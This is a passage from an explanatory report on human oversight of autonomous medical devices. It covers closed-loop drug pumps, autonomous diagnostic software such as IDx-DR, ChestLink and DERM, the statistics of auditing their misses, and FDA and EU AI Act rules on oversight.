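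In an early system that relied on intermittent cuff readings, monitoring failures forced staff to interrupt automatic control in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because shivering disturbed the measurement. If about one patient in nine needs a fallback, the fallback is part of the device's ordinary use, and the manufacturer should design it as carefully as it designs the controller.

### Independent sensors and other signs of a fault

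The FDA notes that a manufacturer can add sensors for redundancy or for more information about the patient. With two sensors, a device can detect a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong. With a third, it can use the majority reading, provided the sensors don't share a weakness, such as reliance on a single arterial catheter that could kink.

The pump mechanism may also need monitoring, since the patient can receive a different dose from the one the algorithm requested. Another warning sign is a delivery rate that stays at its maximum for longer than expected while blood pressure remains below target. The patient may be bleeding, or the drug may not be reaching the vein. The pump can't distinguish between these causes, but it can report that it is no longer controlling the patient's blood pressure.

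Several controllers on one patient can also interfere with one another. The FDA gives the example of a device that controls blood pressure with one drug and depth of anaesthesia with another. Anaesthetics lower blood pressure, so when the anaesthetic is deepened, the blood pressure controller gives more norepinephrine to compensate. Each controller can hold its target while both doses climb. *Supervisory Algorithm for Autonomous Hemodynamic Management Systems* notes that such algorithms normally address one condition and do not account for the patient's overall state. Supervisory software could compare the two doses and decide which treatment takes priority, but its rules would need testing too.

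### A loose sensor, from detection to handover

The example below follows one failure in the norepinephrine pump. The patient has a target pressure of 65 and is receiving 10 micrograms a minute. The pump checks the pressure every five seconds, as Sriram and colleagues' controller did. The other times in the example are assumptions.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The patient turns over and pulls the sensor cable loose. The reading drops from 66 to 0. |
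| 5 s | The pump rejects the reading as implausible and keeps the infusion at 10. |
| 15 s | After three bad readings, the pump leaves automatic control, holds the infusion at 10, sounds an alarm and inflates an arm cuff. |
| 50 s | The cuff reads 64, and the screen shows this next to the alarm message. |
| 2 min 30 s | A nurse arrives, reconnects the cable and checks that the sensor is level with the heart. |
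| 4 min | The signal has been good for a minute and agrees with the cuff. The pump offers to resume and asks whether the nurse changed the dose. |
| 4 min 15 s | The nurse confirms, and automatic control resumes from 10. |

Without the check at five seconds, the controller would have treated the reading of 0 as a catastrophic fall in pressure and increased the drug towards its maximum. But a cardiac arrest can make the pressure plunge within seconds, so the pump must not dismiss the reading silently. If a separate oxygen probe still detects a pulse, a loose cable is more likely, but the alarm should still sound.

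The screen could show: "Pressure sensor disconnected at 03:14. Infusion fixed at 10. Pressure was 64 to 67 for the past hour. Cuff now reads 64. Reconnect the cable or set a dose." A nurse who has just run from another bed can understand that in a few seconds.

The controller also has to stop adding up the gap between target and reading while the reading is false. Over four minutes, a false gap of 65 adds up to 15,600 (65 × 240 seconds). A real gap of 5 would take 52 minutes to reach that total. If the pump kept the total, it would give far too much drug on resuming, even with a perfect sensor. Engineers call this build-up windup, and Felippe and colleagues list protection against it among the needs of more complex controllers.

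### Stop, hold or return to a preset dose?

In the example, the pump held its last dose. It could also have stopped the drug or switched to a dose that a doctor had set in advance. To compare the three options, assume that each microgram a minute raises blood pressure by 2 millimetres of mercury and that the preset dose is 8 micrograms a minute. The table shows where the pressure would settle in three patients who all have a target of 65.

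| Patient when the sensor fails | Stop | Hold the last dose | Preset dose of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady on 10, with a pressure of 45 without the drug | 45 | **65** | 61 |
| Same patient, but briefly on 20 because of a dip that has just ended | 45 | 85 | **61** |
| Recovering, with a pressure of 63 without the drug, but on 20 because the failing sensor had been reading too low | **63** | 103 | 79 |

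Each fallback is the best choice for one patient and a poor one for another. Stopping the infusion also takes effect quickly. Sriram and colleagues put the mean half-life of norepinephrine at about 2.4 minutes, so only about 24% of its effect would remain after five minutes. By then, the steady patient's pressure would have fallen from 65 to about 50.

The pump could choose better by using its own records. Its average dose over the previous half hour would distinguish the steady patient from the one with a brief dip. That average wouldn't help the third patient if the sensor had been wrong throughout, but a cuff reading would. Felippe and colleagues suggest cuff readings as a backup input, with small dose changes between readings and a warning to the clinician if two readings in a row are unavailable. This would be slower than normal control but safer than any fixed dose for a patient whose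 condition is changing.

The right fallback depends on the treatment. If a patient's breathing slows, stopping an opioid is usually the right response. A ventilator can't stop if the patient isn't breathing, so it needs a backup pattern of breaths. An insulin pump with a programmed background rate can return to that rate, but the iLet doesn't have one.

The right fallback also depends on who is nearby. The FDA advises manufacturers to consider how quickly the user can react, whether the user can reach the necessary controls and what training the response requires. A fixed dose that is safe for ten minutes is adequate if a nurse always arrives within three minutes, but not if the patient is at home and the only person who could help is a sleeping relative.

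### Displays, alarms and remote monitoring

The 2020 amendment to IEC 60601-1-10 requires the device to display the target, the dose or controller output, the measured variable and any other patient measurement the controller uses. The IEC's example of such an additional measurement is pulse rate, which an oxygen controller for newborns uses to adjust how strongly it responds. A false pulse rate could change the baby's oxygen even though the saturation reading was correct, and a nurse who couldn't see the pulse rate would have little chance of working out why.

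The device must also be able to log these values, at a resolution and for a duration that depend on the hazards (IEC). An hourly record would miss most faults in a pump that adjusts every five seconds.

Current values alone don't show a trend, so the FDA recommends displaying past doses as well. One reason is that a device can mask a patient's decline by compensating for it. The FDA also recommends a warning when the device approaches its limits. If the norepinephrine rate is rising by 1 microgram per minute every ten minutes, a warning at 16 gives the nurse 40 minutes before the pump reaches its maximum of 20.

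If a manufacturer relies on an alert to control a risk, the FDA says it should evaluate that alert as part of the alarm system. A small message in the corner of the screen therefore shouldn't count as protection unless tests show that people notice it.

Remote monitoring can send an alarm to a nurse in another room or to a parent's phone, but it adds a communication link that can fail. The guidance lists communication failures and cybersecurity threats among the hazards of closed-loop devices. If the phone is silent, the patient may be well or the link may be down. To tell these apart, the device can send a regular signal, and the phone can sound an alarm if the signal stops. The person who receives the alarm must still be able to act on it, such as by calling someone at the bedside.

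### Testing the device and its users

Manufacturers can test many of these functions on virtual patients before real ones. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes a typical method, in which engineers build a mathematical model of the body, vary its parameters to create many synthetic patients, and run the controller on each. They can also connect the real pump to a simulated patient to see how the hardware behaves in real time.

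Virtual patients are useful for testing rare combinations of faults, but good results can be misleading. In Sriram and colleagues' computer model, 95% of simulated patients were within 5 mmHg of the target blood pressure after about five simulated minutes. When they gave norepinephrine to a pig, its blood pressure did not settle at the target in any trial. The pig was cold, bleeding and undergoing major surgery, which made the test harsh, but a pump for critically ill patients will also face harsh conditions. The FDA recommends checking such models against data not used to build them.

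Users need testing as well. If the device's instructions tell them to recognise an unsafe condition and step in, the FDA wants test results showing that this adequately controls the risk. Participants should have the same training as ordinary users. The tests should also look for complacency and automation bias, and some may have to take place during real use.

The FDA suggests letting users experience failures in training, including automation errors, alarms that don't sound and rare emergencies. Users should learn to switch out of automatic mode and to recognise when the device is close to its limits. For example, a nurse might supervise a simulated patient whose dose slowly rises while the pressure stays at 65 and no alarm sounds. This would teach the nurse what the problem looks like from the bedside, which a lecture on automation bias can't do.

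This advice is sensible and agrees with Bainbridge's case for practising on simulators. But the guidance gives no evidence of how much such training reduces errors, how long the benefit lasts or how often users should repeat the training. It also makes no specific recommendations for clinical studies, because closed-loop devices vary so much.

### Better numbers and better outcomes

Closed-loop devices are often very good at keeping a measurement near its target. Felippe and colleagues cite observational data in which patients whose norepinephrine was adjusted manually were outside their target range about half the time.

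Even simple automatic rules can do well. One early system turned a blood pressure drug on below a threshold and off above it, and kept 94.6% of readings within 20% of the target, with a median error of 6.0%. A later controller adjusted the dose in proportion to how far blood pressure was from the target. Its median error was 5.4% when it infused the drug continuously and 4.4% when it gave a small dose after each reading. The two systems were tested in different studies, so only the last two figures can be fairly compared.

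In 2022 Olivier Desebbe and colleagues reported a randomised trial of automatic norepinephrine dosing in 40 patients after heart surgery. Over two hours, patients whose dose was adjusted automatically had low blood pressure for a median of 1.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for those whose nurses adjusted it. This is a large improvement in control, but 40 patients are far too few to show whether it prevents kidney damage or death.

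Automatic oxygen control in newborns has more evidence on outcomes. In a 2011 crossover study of 32 premature infants, Nelson Claure and colleagues found that automatic control increased the share of time in the target range from 32% to 40% and reduced manual oxygen adjustments from about 112 a day to 10.

The much larger trial by Franz and colleagues found no clear difference in death or serious complications. If the observed difference of two percentage points were real, a trial would need roughly 19,000 infants to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result therefore doesn't rule out a small benefit that would matter to many families.

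Closed-loop ventilation shows a similar pattern. In a 2020 trial of 220 patients after heart surgery, Ashley De Bie and colleagues found that automatic ventilation increased the share of time patients spent in the best range by about 30 percentage points. ACTiVE, a later randomised trial of about 1,200 intensive care patients, found no significant increase in the number of days patients were alive and off the ventilator.

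Keeping a measured value closer to its target might not help the patient. The manual group may already have been close enough to the target, or the underlying disease may matter much more than the remaining error. The target may also be wrong, in which case a more accurate controller only keeps the patient closer to the wrong value.

For anaesthesia, a small trial did find a difference that patients might notice. Alexandre Joosten and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 90 older surgical patients to manual care or to several closed-loop systems that together controlled anaesthesia, fluids and ventilation. A week after surgery, the closed-loop group scored about one point higher on a 30-point test of thinking and memory. The trial can't show which system was responsible, and an effect this small needs to be confirmed in a larger trial.

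### The rise and fall of SEDASYS

Johnson & Johnson's SEDASYS had strong safeguards but still needed a human expert nearby. It gave the sedative propofol to people having a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper digestive tract. Propofol takes effect and wears off quickly, but too much can stop a patient's breathing, so anaesthesia professionals usually give it.

The machine monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rhythm and blood pressure. It also tested consciousness by asking the patient, through an earpiece, to squeeze a vibrating handset. If the patient showed signs of too much sedation, the machine could reduce or stop the drug by itself, but only a clinician could increase the dose. This makes sense because making an anxious patient wait for more propofol is much safer than delaying help for one who has stopped breathing.

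In the main trial, 1,000 patients received either SEDASYS or the usual sedatives from the endoscopy team. A measure that combined the depth and duration of low oxygen was about a quarter as large in the SEDASYS group, and those patients recovered faster. The trial didn't compare the machine with an anaesthetist giving propofol, so it couldn't show that SEDASYS was a safe replacement for one.

The FDA rejected the device in 2010 and approved it in May 2013, after an appeal. The agency limited its use to fairly healthy adults under light or moderate sedation. An anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available to help or advise, but didn't have to be in the room. This was a reasonable precaution, since the machine could stop the propofol but couldn't open a blocked airway or breathe for the patient.

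The condition also weakened the business case, because much of the expected saving came from needing fewer anaesthesia professionals. Many doctors and patients preferred deeper sedation than the machine could give, and anaesthetists' organisations had opposed it. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling SEDASYS in 2016, after poor sales. A safety problem was not the reason, so the episode is better evidence about the market for partial automation than about the danger of the machine.

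## When can a diagnostic device work without a person checking each result?

Diagnostic software does nothing to the body, so a clinician could in principle check each result before anyone acts on it. That makes it easier to supervise than Sriram and colleagues' experimental norepinephrine controller, which adjusted its pump every five seconds. Even so, several products now issue some results that no clinician has looked at. The argument for allowing this has three premises and a conclusion:

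1. Checking every result uses up scarce expert time, and the device's output biases the person who checks it.
2. Within a narrow use, a device can perform well enough alone.
3. Periodic audit, in which experts re-examine a sample of results, can detect a decline in performance.
4. Clinicians may therefore stop reviewing each case.

Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* emphasizes this case and adds that manufacturers use the reviewing clinician as a "crutch" to shift risk onto their customers. Hardian is a consultancy whose clients include Oxipit, which developed one of the products discussed below.

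### What checking costs and what it catches

Software that marks possible abnormalities can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which marks are right, according to Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026).

The best figures on the effect of human review are for DERM, a Skin Analytics program that assesses photographs of skin lesions after a GP has made an urgent referral for suspected cancer. NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and tests to use, assessed DERM in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). If DERM alone detects 95% of cancers, NICE's assessors estimate that a second read by a health professional would raise this to about 98%.

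About 60 in every 1,000 people with urgent referrals turn out to have skin cancer. DERM alone would miss three of the 60, and DERM with a second reader would miss about one. To catch the other two, the reader would have to look at every lesion that DERM labelled benign. If DERM correctly clears 70% of people without cancer, as it did at two NHS hospitals, that means about 660 lesions. At the company's price of £17 per read, finding the two extra cancers would cost about £11,000.

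Second readers at those hospitals also overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed. In the example, they would send on roughly 260 to 330 people to find two more cancers. These readers seem to have been cautious, whereas readers with automation bias would have deferred to the software and overturned very few discharges. However, some of the people they sent on may have had other skin conditions that needed a doctor.

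Having a person check each result can also delay it. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* compared ways of reading eye photographs. Among patients with a positive result, 35.5% went to their follow-up appointment when software alone read the photographs, compared with about 12% when people read them with or without software. Getting the result sooner may explain the difference, but the groups may also have differed in other ways.

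However, reading X-rays sooner doesn't always speed up diagnosis. In a trial of 93,326 chest X-rays at five NHS hospitals, software moved suspicious X-rays up the queue. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis differed by two days (44 against 46), which was not statistically significant. According to UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*, the delays were in the scans, clinic appointments and meetings that followed.

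### Eye screening with IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and early treatment prevents much of this. IDx-DR lets a primary care clinic screen for the damage without an eye specialist. A staff member takes four photographs, and the software checks whether they are clear enough. If they are, the doctor gets one of two results, according to Retinal Physician: refer the patient to an eye care professional, or rescreen in 12 months.

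The FDA authorised its first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, IDx-DR, in April 2018. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* puts the device in Class II, the middle of three risk classes, and permits its use for adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* gives essentially the same use for a version cleared in 2022.

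The evidence for the original authorisation came from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Michael Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR. The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider images and scans of the same eyes for a specialist centre to grade. The comparison was demanding because the experts' images covered more than twice as much of the retina.

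Of the 198 people with more than mild disease, IDx-DR found 173 and missed 25, a sensitivity of 87.2% after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2). It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 people without it. About one in 23 of the 581 people it cleared had more than mild disease. Few of the misses were urgent. By the centre's grading of the photographs, IDx-DR missed one of 38 people whose sight was under threat, or four of 51 if the scans are counted too.

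Whether a test that finds 87% of cases is good enough depends on the alternative. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should, and for someone who would otherwise go untested, it is a large improvement. It is less attractive to someone who would otherwise see an ophthalmologist, who might also notice a different disease. In the trial, IDx-DR did not flag six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, because its makers had not designed it to look for one.

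Patients whose photographs the software can't read need to be examined by a person. In the trial, this happened with 33 of 852 patients (4%), and ten of those 33 had the disease, so an unreadable photograph is not evidence that a patient is free of it.

The share of patients who get no result can be much higher elsewhere. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. They did not use eye drops to widen the pupils, and they allowed no second attempt once the software had rejected a photograph. IDx-DR gave a result for only 63.4% of patients. Small pupils and cataracts were associated with failure. Practice also mattered. One medical student's share of unusable images fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six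 months.

When IDx-DR gave a result, it overstated the severity of the disease in 41.0% of patients and understated it, the more dangerous error, in 4.8%. The hospital's patients included children and people already treated for retinopathy, whom the American authorisation excludes, so the study is better evidence of how the product performs outside its permitted use than within it.

### Normal chest X-rays with ChestLink

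Oxipit's ChestLink automatically reports and signs off adult chest X-rays in which it detects no abnormalities and sends all others to a radiologist, according to *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* by Sectra, the imaging company that now owns Oxipit. ChestLink has a CE mark, which allows its sale in the European Union, as a Class IIb device, the second-highest risk class (AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*). A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, has used it for routine check-ups of employees and drivers (AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*).

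As of April 2026, British hospitals could not use AI to report normal chest X-rays without a person checking each result. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that UK radiation rules required a person to sign every report.

Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* covers a retrospective Danish study of 1,529 patients, 1,100 of whom had abnormal chest X-rays. The AI, ChestLink, correctly flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays and 99.8% of the critical ones, according to Health Imaging. It achieved this by clearing few X-rays, only 28% of the normal ones, or 7.8% of the whole set. These percentages imply that it cleared about 130 X-rays, of which about ten were abnormal and one was critical. Abnormal X-rays were common in this sample, so about one in 13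 of those cleared was abnormal even with a sensitivity of 99.1%.

A larger UK study compared ChestLink with clinicians' reports. Clinicians had reported an abnormality in 426 of the 9,821 films that ChestLink called normal. Only 15 of these disagreements were clinically significant, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. Clinicians had reported the films in both studies, so neither study shows what happens to patients when no clinician reads the film.

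The choice of denominator can also make a miss rate misleading. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a different product, Annalise, in the background on 63,083 films at five NHS hospital sites. They found 31 clinically significant misses and gave the rate as 0.05% of all films. But Annalise could miss something only on the 12,422 films it labelled normal. For a patient with one of those films, the risk was 0.25%, or about one in 400.

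### Skin lesions with DERM

DERM has the riskiest use of the three products because a wrong "benign" result can delay melanoma treatment. Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone. If DERM labels it benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on when to seek help again. If DERM labels it cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case.

DERM has a CE mark in Class III, the highest risk class, and can work with or without a person checking each result. In May 2025 NICE recommended it for adults for three years, on condition that the company collects more evidence. DERM isn't suitable for lesions on the palms, soles or nails, or under hair, and about 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible. NICE also requires a health professional to review every case in people with black or brown skin.

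NICE considered two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists:

| Comparison | Cancers DERM detected | Cancers dermatologists detected | Non-cancers DERM cleared | Non-cancers dermatologists cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists working from images | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Dermatologists seeing patients in person | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |

Neither study was designed to show that DERM is equivalent to a dermatologist, and the confidence intervals for cancer detection overlapped in both. NICE found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers, which is weaker than evidence that it doesn't.

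Data from routine use are more plentiful but have gaps. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, some of whom worked for Skin Analytics, followed 14,500 cases at two NHS hospitals and had confirmed outcomes for 8,571 lesions (*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, 2023). In a commentary with the same title, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) pointed out that the algorithm had changed partway through the study. The reply, *Response*, accepted some attrition bias, which arises when patients with unknown outcomes differ from the rest, but denied that it substantially undermined the results. This bias is hard to avoid, since a cancer that DERM has classified as benign may enter the data only if the patient comes back.

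In October 2026 DERM began a three-year rollout to all 18 NHS trusts in South East England, which will cover another 9 million people. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 25 trusts already used it. By the company's own monitoring, DERM is right 99.5% of the time when it rules out skin cancer. A program that called every lesion benign would be right about 94% of the time, so that figure is less impressive than it sounds. At 99.5%, about one in 200 cleared patients has a cancer.

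A device's permitted use may also expand before there is enough evidence to support the change. In June 2026 Skin Analytics (2026) announced that a version called DERM Zero had been certified for use with a standard smartphone. If the photographs are now taken without a magnifying lens, accuracy figures from the older version may not apply.

### What counts as a miss?

The miss rate among cleared cases depends heavily on how serious a miss has to be before anyone counts it.

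| Product and source | Cleared | Any disease or abnormality missed | Serious disease missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR (Abràmoff and colleagues) | 581 people | 25 (1 in 23) | 1 (1 in 581) |
| ChestLink (AuntMinnie) | 9,821 films | 426 (1 in 23) | 15 (1 in 655) |

For both products, the stricter definition makes the software look more than 20 times worse. Which column is right depends on whether a minor finding would change the patient's treatment. Nash and colleagues note that doctors have no agreed definition of a "normal" chest X-ray, and want one in place before hospitals let such software work alone.

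A device's measured sensitivity also depends on the grading scheme. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which an earlier version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% under one scheme and 68% under another. A claim that a device performs well enough therefore needs to define what counts as a missed case.

### How much an audit can establish

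Suppose a device misses disease in a proportion *p* of the cases it clears. The chance that *n* randomly chosen cleared cases contain no miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a simple rule for an audit that finds nothing wrong:

95% upper bound on the miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

To show that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, auditors would have to examine about 3,000 cleared cases without finding a miss. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* reports that two specialists looked at photographs of 795 patients whom IDx-DR had cleared and agreed with every result. That puts the upper bound on the miss rate at 3 ÷ 795, or about 1 in 265, but only for disease visible in the photographs. The trial by Abràmoff and colleagues found more misses, probably in part because its experts could see more of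 the retina.

Suppose a hospital's software clears 200 chest X-rays a day and radiologists re-read a random 5% of them, or ten a day. The radiologists need 300 days to re-read 3,000 X-rays, and by then 60,000 patients have had a report that no radiologist checked at the time. If the true miss rate is 1 in 1,000, the software missed disease in about 60 of those patients.

If auditors examine a fraction *f* of cleared cases, about 3 ÷ *f* misses will occur before they have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is 60 misses if they audit 5% of cases and 15 if they audit 20%. The number depends only on the share of cases audited. A higher miss rate makes the misses accumulate sooner, but it does not reduce the number of patients affected before the audit finds one.

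A few misses are expected, so one miss doesn't prove that performance has declined. Suppose the hospital reviews audited films in batches of 1,000 and suspends the software if a batch contains four or more misses. With a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, this rule gives a false alarm in about 2% of batches. If a new X-ray machine then raises the rate to 5 in 1,000, the next full batch has about a 74% chance of triggering the rule. But that batch takes 100 days to collect, during which the software clears 20,000 patients and misses disease in about 100 of them. There is about a one in four chance that the hospital would not notice the decline until the software had cleared at least another 20,000 patients.

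A running count would detect problems sooner than fixed batches but would raise more false alarms. Indirect signs, such as the number of films the software clears each day, can reveal problems even sooner. If the hospital takes 1,000 films a day and the software normally clears 200, the number would rarely exceed 225 by chance alone. A day with 260 would be an immediate warning that something had changed, though staff would still have to find out whether patients were being harmed.

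Vara, a Berlin company, uses signals of this kind for screening mammograms. Its monitoring system tracks changes in equipment, daily performance, and rates of cancer detection and recall. If these move outside set limits, radiologists at the site go back to reading every mammogram. In September 2026 Vara obtained the first CE mark for software that reports normal screening mammograms with no radiologist. However, The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that in Vara's largest published study, radiologists read the mammograms with the software's support. Good monitoring is especially important when the evidence for autonomous use is indirect, but Vara gives no figure for how many women would be screened before the system detected a decline in performance.

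### What an audit can overlook

A device can fail in a small group of patients with little effect on its overall miss rate. Stakeholders told NICE that Black and Asian patients account for under 0.5% of the UK's skin cancer diagnoses. If DERM missed every one of those cancers, its overall sensitivity would fall by less than half a percentage point, too little for any routine audit to detect. Auditors would have to sample such groups separately and heavily. Until they have enough data, NICE's requirement for a second read is a sensible precaution.

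The auditors can also be wrong. Most of the misses that Storey and colleagues found involved subtle or overlapping lesions, which a radiologist might overlook as well. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who no longer see normal films may lose their sense of what normal looks like. They suggest giving radiologists a random selection of the films the software has cleared, which would also serve as an audit. They don't think hospitals can rely on reports of harm instead, because staff report so few problems with medical devices.

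### Protecting this patient or the next one

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow. A reader who checks a result before it goes out can help the patient concerned, whereas an audit mostly helps later patients by revealing that the device needs repair. In the batch example, the auditors would re-read the films of about five of the 100 patients with missed disease. The argument therefore also needs the premise that cleared patients either have some other protection or gain enough from autonomous use to outweigh the loss of the check.

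IDx-DR meets this condition fairly well. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, and a cleared patient should be tested again in 12 months. If misses in successive years were independent, the chance of missing the same patient twice would be about 1.6% (0.128²). The true figure is probably higher, because the same eye may be hard to photograph both times, and many patients won't return on schedule. But without the device, many of them would probably not be examined at all.

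When a device reads a chest X-ray on its own, the doctor who requested the X-ray is the safeguard. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. In their proposed system, that doctor could still ask a radiologist to look at the X-ray. This works only if the doctor treats "no abnormality" as one piece of evidence rather than as conclusive.

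The protection is weakest for skin lesions, because patients who have been told a lesion is benign have to notice that it is changing and come back. The best argument for autonomous use here is that dermatologists could use the time they saved to see patients on routine waiting lists sooner. Skin Analytics told NICE that a third of high-risk skin cancers start on those lists, where people can wait up to 12 months. Seeing these patients sooner could lead to earlier treatment for more cancers than DERM missed. NICE found it unclear whether DERM would free up dermatologists' time, partly because many people who leave the urgent pathway may join the routine one.

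NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and moving to autonomous use once there is "local confidence". This is a good compromise, because the second read protects the first patients while the hospital learns how DERM performs with its own staff and cameras. NHS England doesn't say how many cases are enough. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 cleared patients have a cancer, a hospital would need about 300 second reads without a miss, costing about £5,100. If DERM misses a cancer in 1 of every 200 patients it clears, most hospitals would find at least one miss in their first 300 second reads and would have to continue for longer.

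## What do regulators require of human oversight, and who answers when it fails?

A hospital that stops giving skin lesions a second read needs to know whether the law allows it, and who will compensate a patient whose melanoma the software missed. The answers vary by country, and some come only from guidance or drafts rather than binding law. Most of these texts require or recommend that makers give people the means to oversee a device, but few call for evidence that the oversight works.

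### Software a clinician can check

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps determine whether software counts as a medical device at all. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition in 2016. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a software function has to meet four criteria to qualify:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern of sensor readings.
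2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to that professional.
4. It is intended to let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not rely primarily on it.

A function that fails any of the four criteria is still a device if it has a medical purpose. Software that gives recommendations to patients or carers is also still a device, however well it explains them.

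The first criterion rules out most autonomous products. IDx-DR, ChestLink and DERM analyse images, and closed-loop devices read sensors. The FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, but the repeated readings of a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. An insulin pump's algorithm is therefore a device, even if the pump's screen explains every dose.

The fourth criterion matters more for software that works from patient records. The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet it, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation. Automation bias also increases when people have to act urgently. For example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted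 problems in the next 24 hours, the FDA would oversee it as a device.

The FDA's current guidance on clinical decision support software is dated 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January. The law firm Covington explains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the January revision moved the time limit from the third criterion to the fourth, but still didn't define "time-critical". A program that suggested a sepsis treatment every four hours could therefore be hard to classify.

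The FDA recommends that developers seeking to meet the fourth criterion describe the software's purpose, inputs, development and test results in plain language, and tell the clinician about missing or unexpected data. It says they may need usability testing in some cases. All of this concerns what the clinician could review, so software doesn't become a device just because doctors accept its advice without checking it.

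That is a weak reason to rely on review. In the 2025 trial of flawed ChatGPT advice, doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and could ignore the advice, but its errors still lowered their scores. The FDA's rules on reporting device incidents also don't cover software that falls outside the device definition, so the agency may never learn that clinicians have stopped checking its output.

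### Does more autonomy mean a higher class?

The FDA puts devices in Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) or Class III (high). The maker of a Class II device usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show that the device is safe and effective. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that most AI-enabled devices so far have been in Class II.

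In a talk in August 2026, Agler advised developers that adding autonomy may change a device's class, and that a former Class II device may need premarket approval. But not every autonomous device belongs in Class III. IDx-DR is in Class II although no clinician checks its results. Autonomy seems to affect a device's class mainly when it creates risks that the existing controls can't handle.

Rule 22 of the EU medical device regulation puts a treatment device in Class III, the highest class, if its built-in diagnostic function largely determines how it manages the patient. The rule lists closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators as examples.

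The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI may eventually lead to clearer American rules. Its scale of autonomy could run from calculating a health risk score to prescribing medication, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that software for patients may need tighter controls, because lay users are less likely to recognise an error. The FDA also proposes a "competency assessment" loosely based on how doctors train.

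The FDA's discussion paper creates no duties. Comments were due by 19 October 2026, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that it is unclear how the proposed risk scale relates to the three existing device classes. Crowell & Moring report that the FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before devices are sold and relying more on monitoring afterwards, which would be risky if hospitals report few of the problems they see.

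### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses human oversight directly. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by an independent body before sale. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

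- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for signs of a fault
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

The list covers information, understanding and a means to act, but not the time to do so. A pump could have a clear screen and a working stop button and still injure the patient before a nurse could use either. The reference to a safe state is useful for treatments such as norepinephrine, where a stop button alone isn't enough.

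Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse with too many patients to answer an alarm arguably lacks that support.

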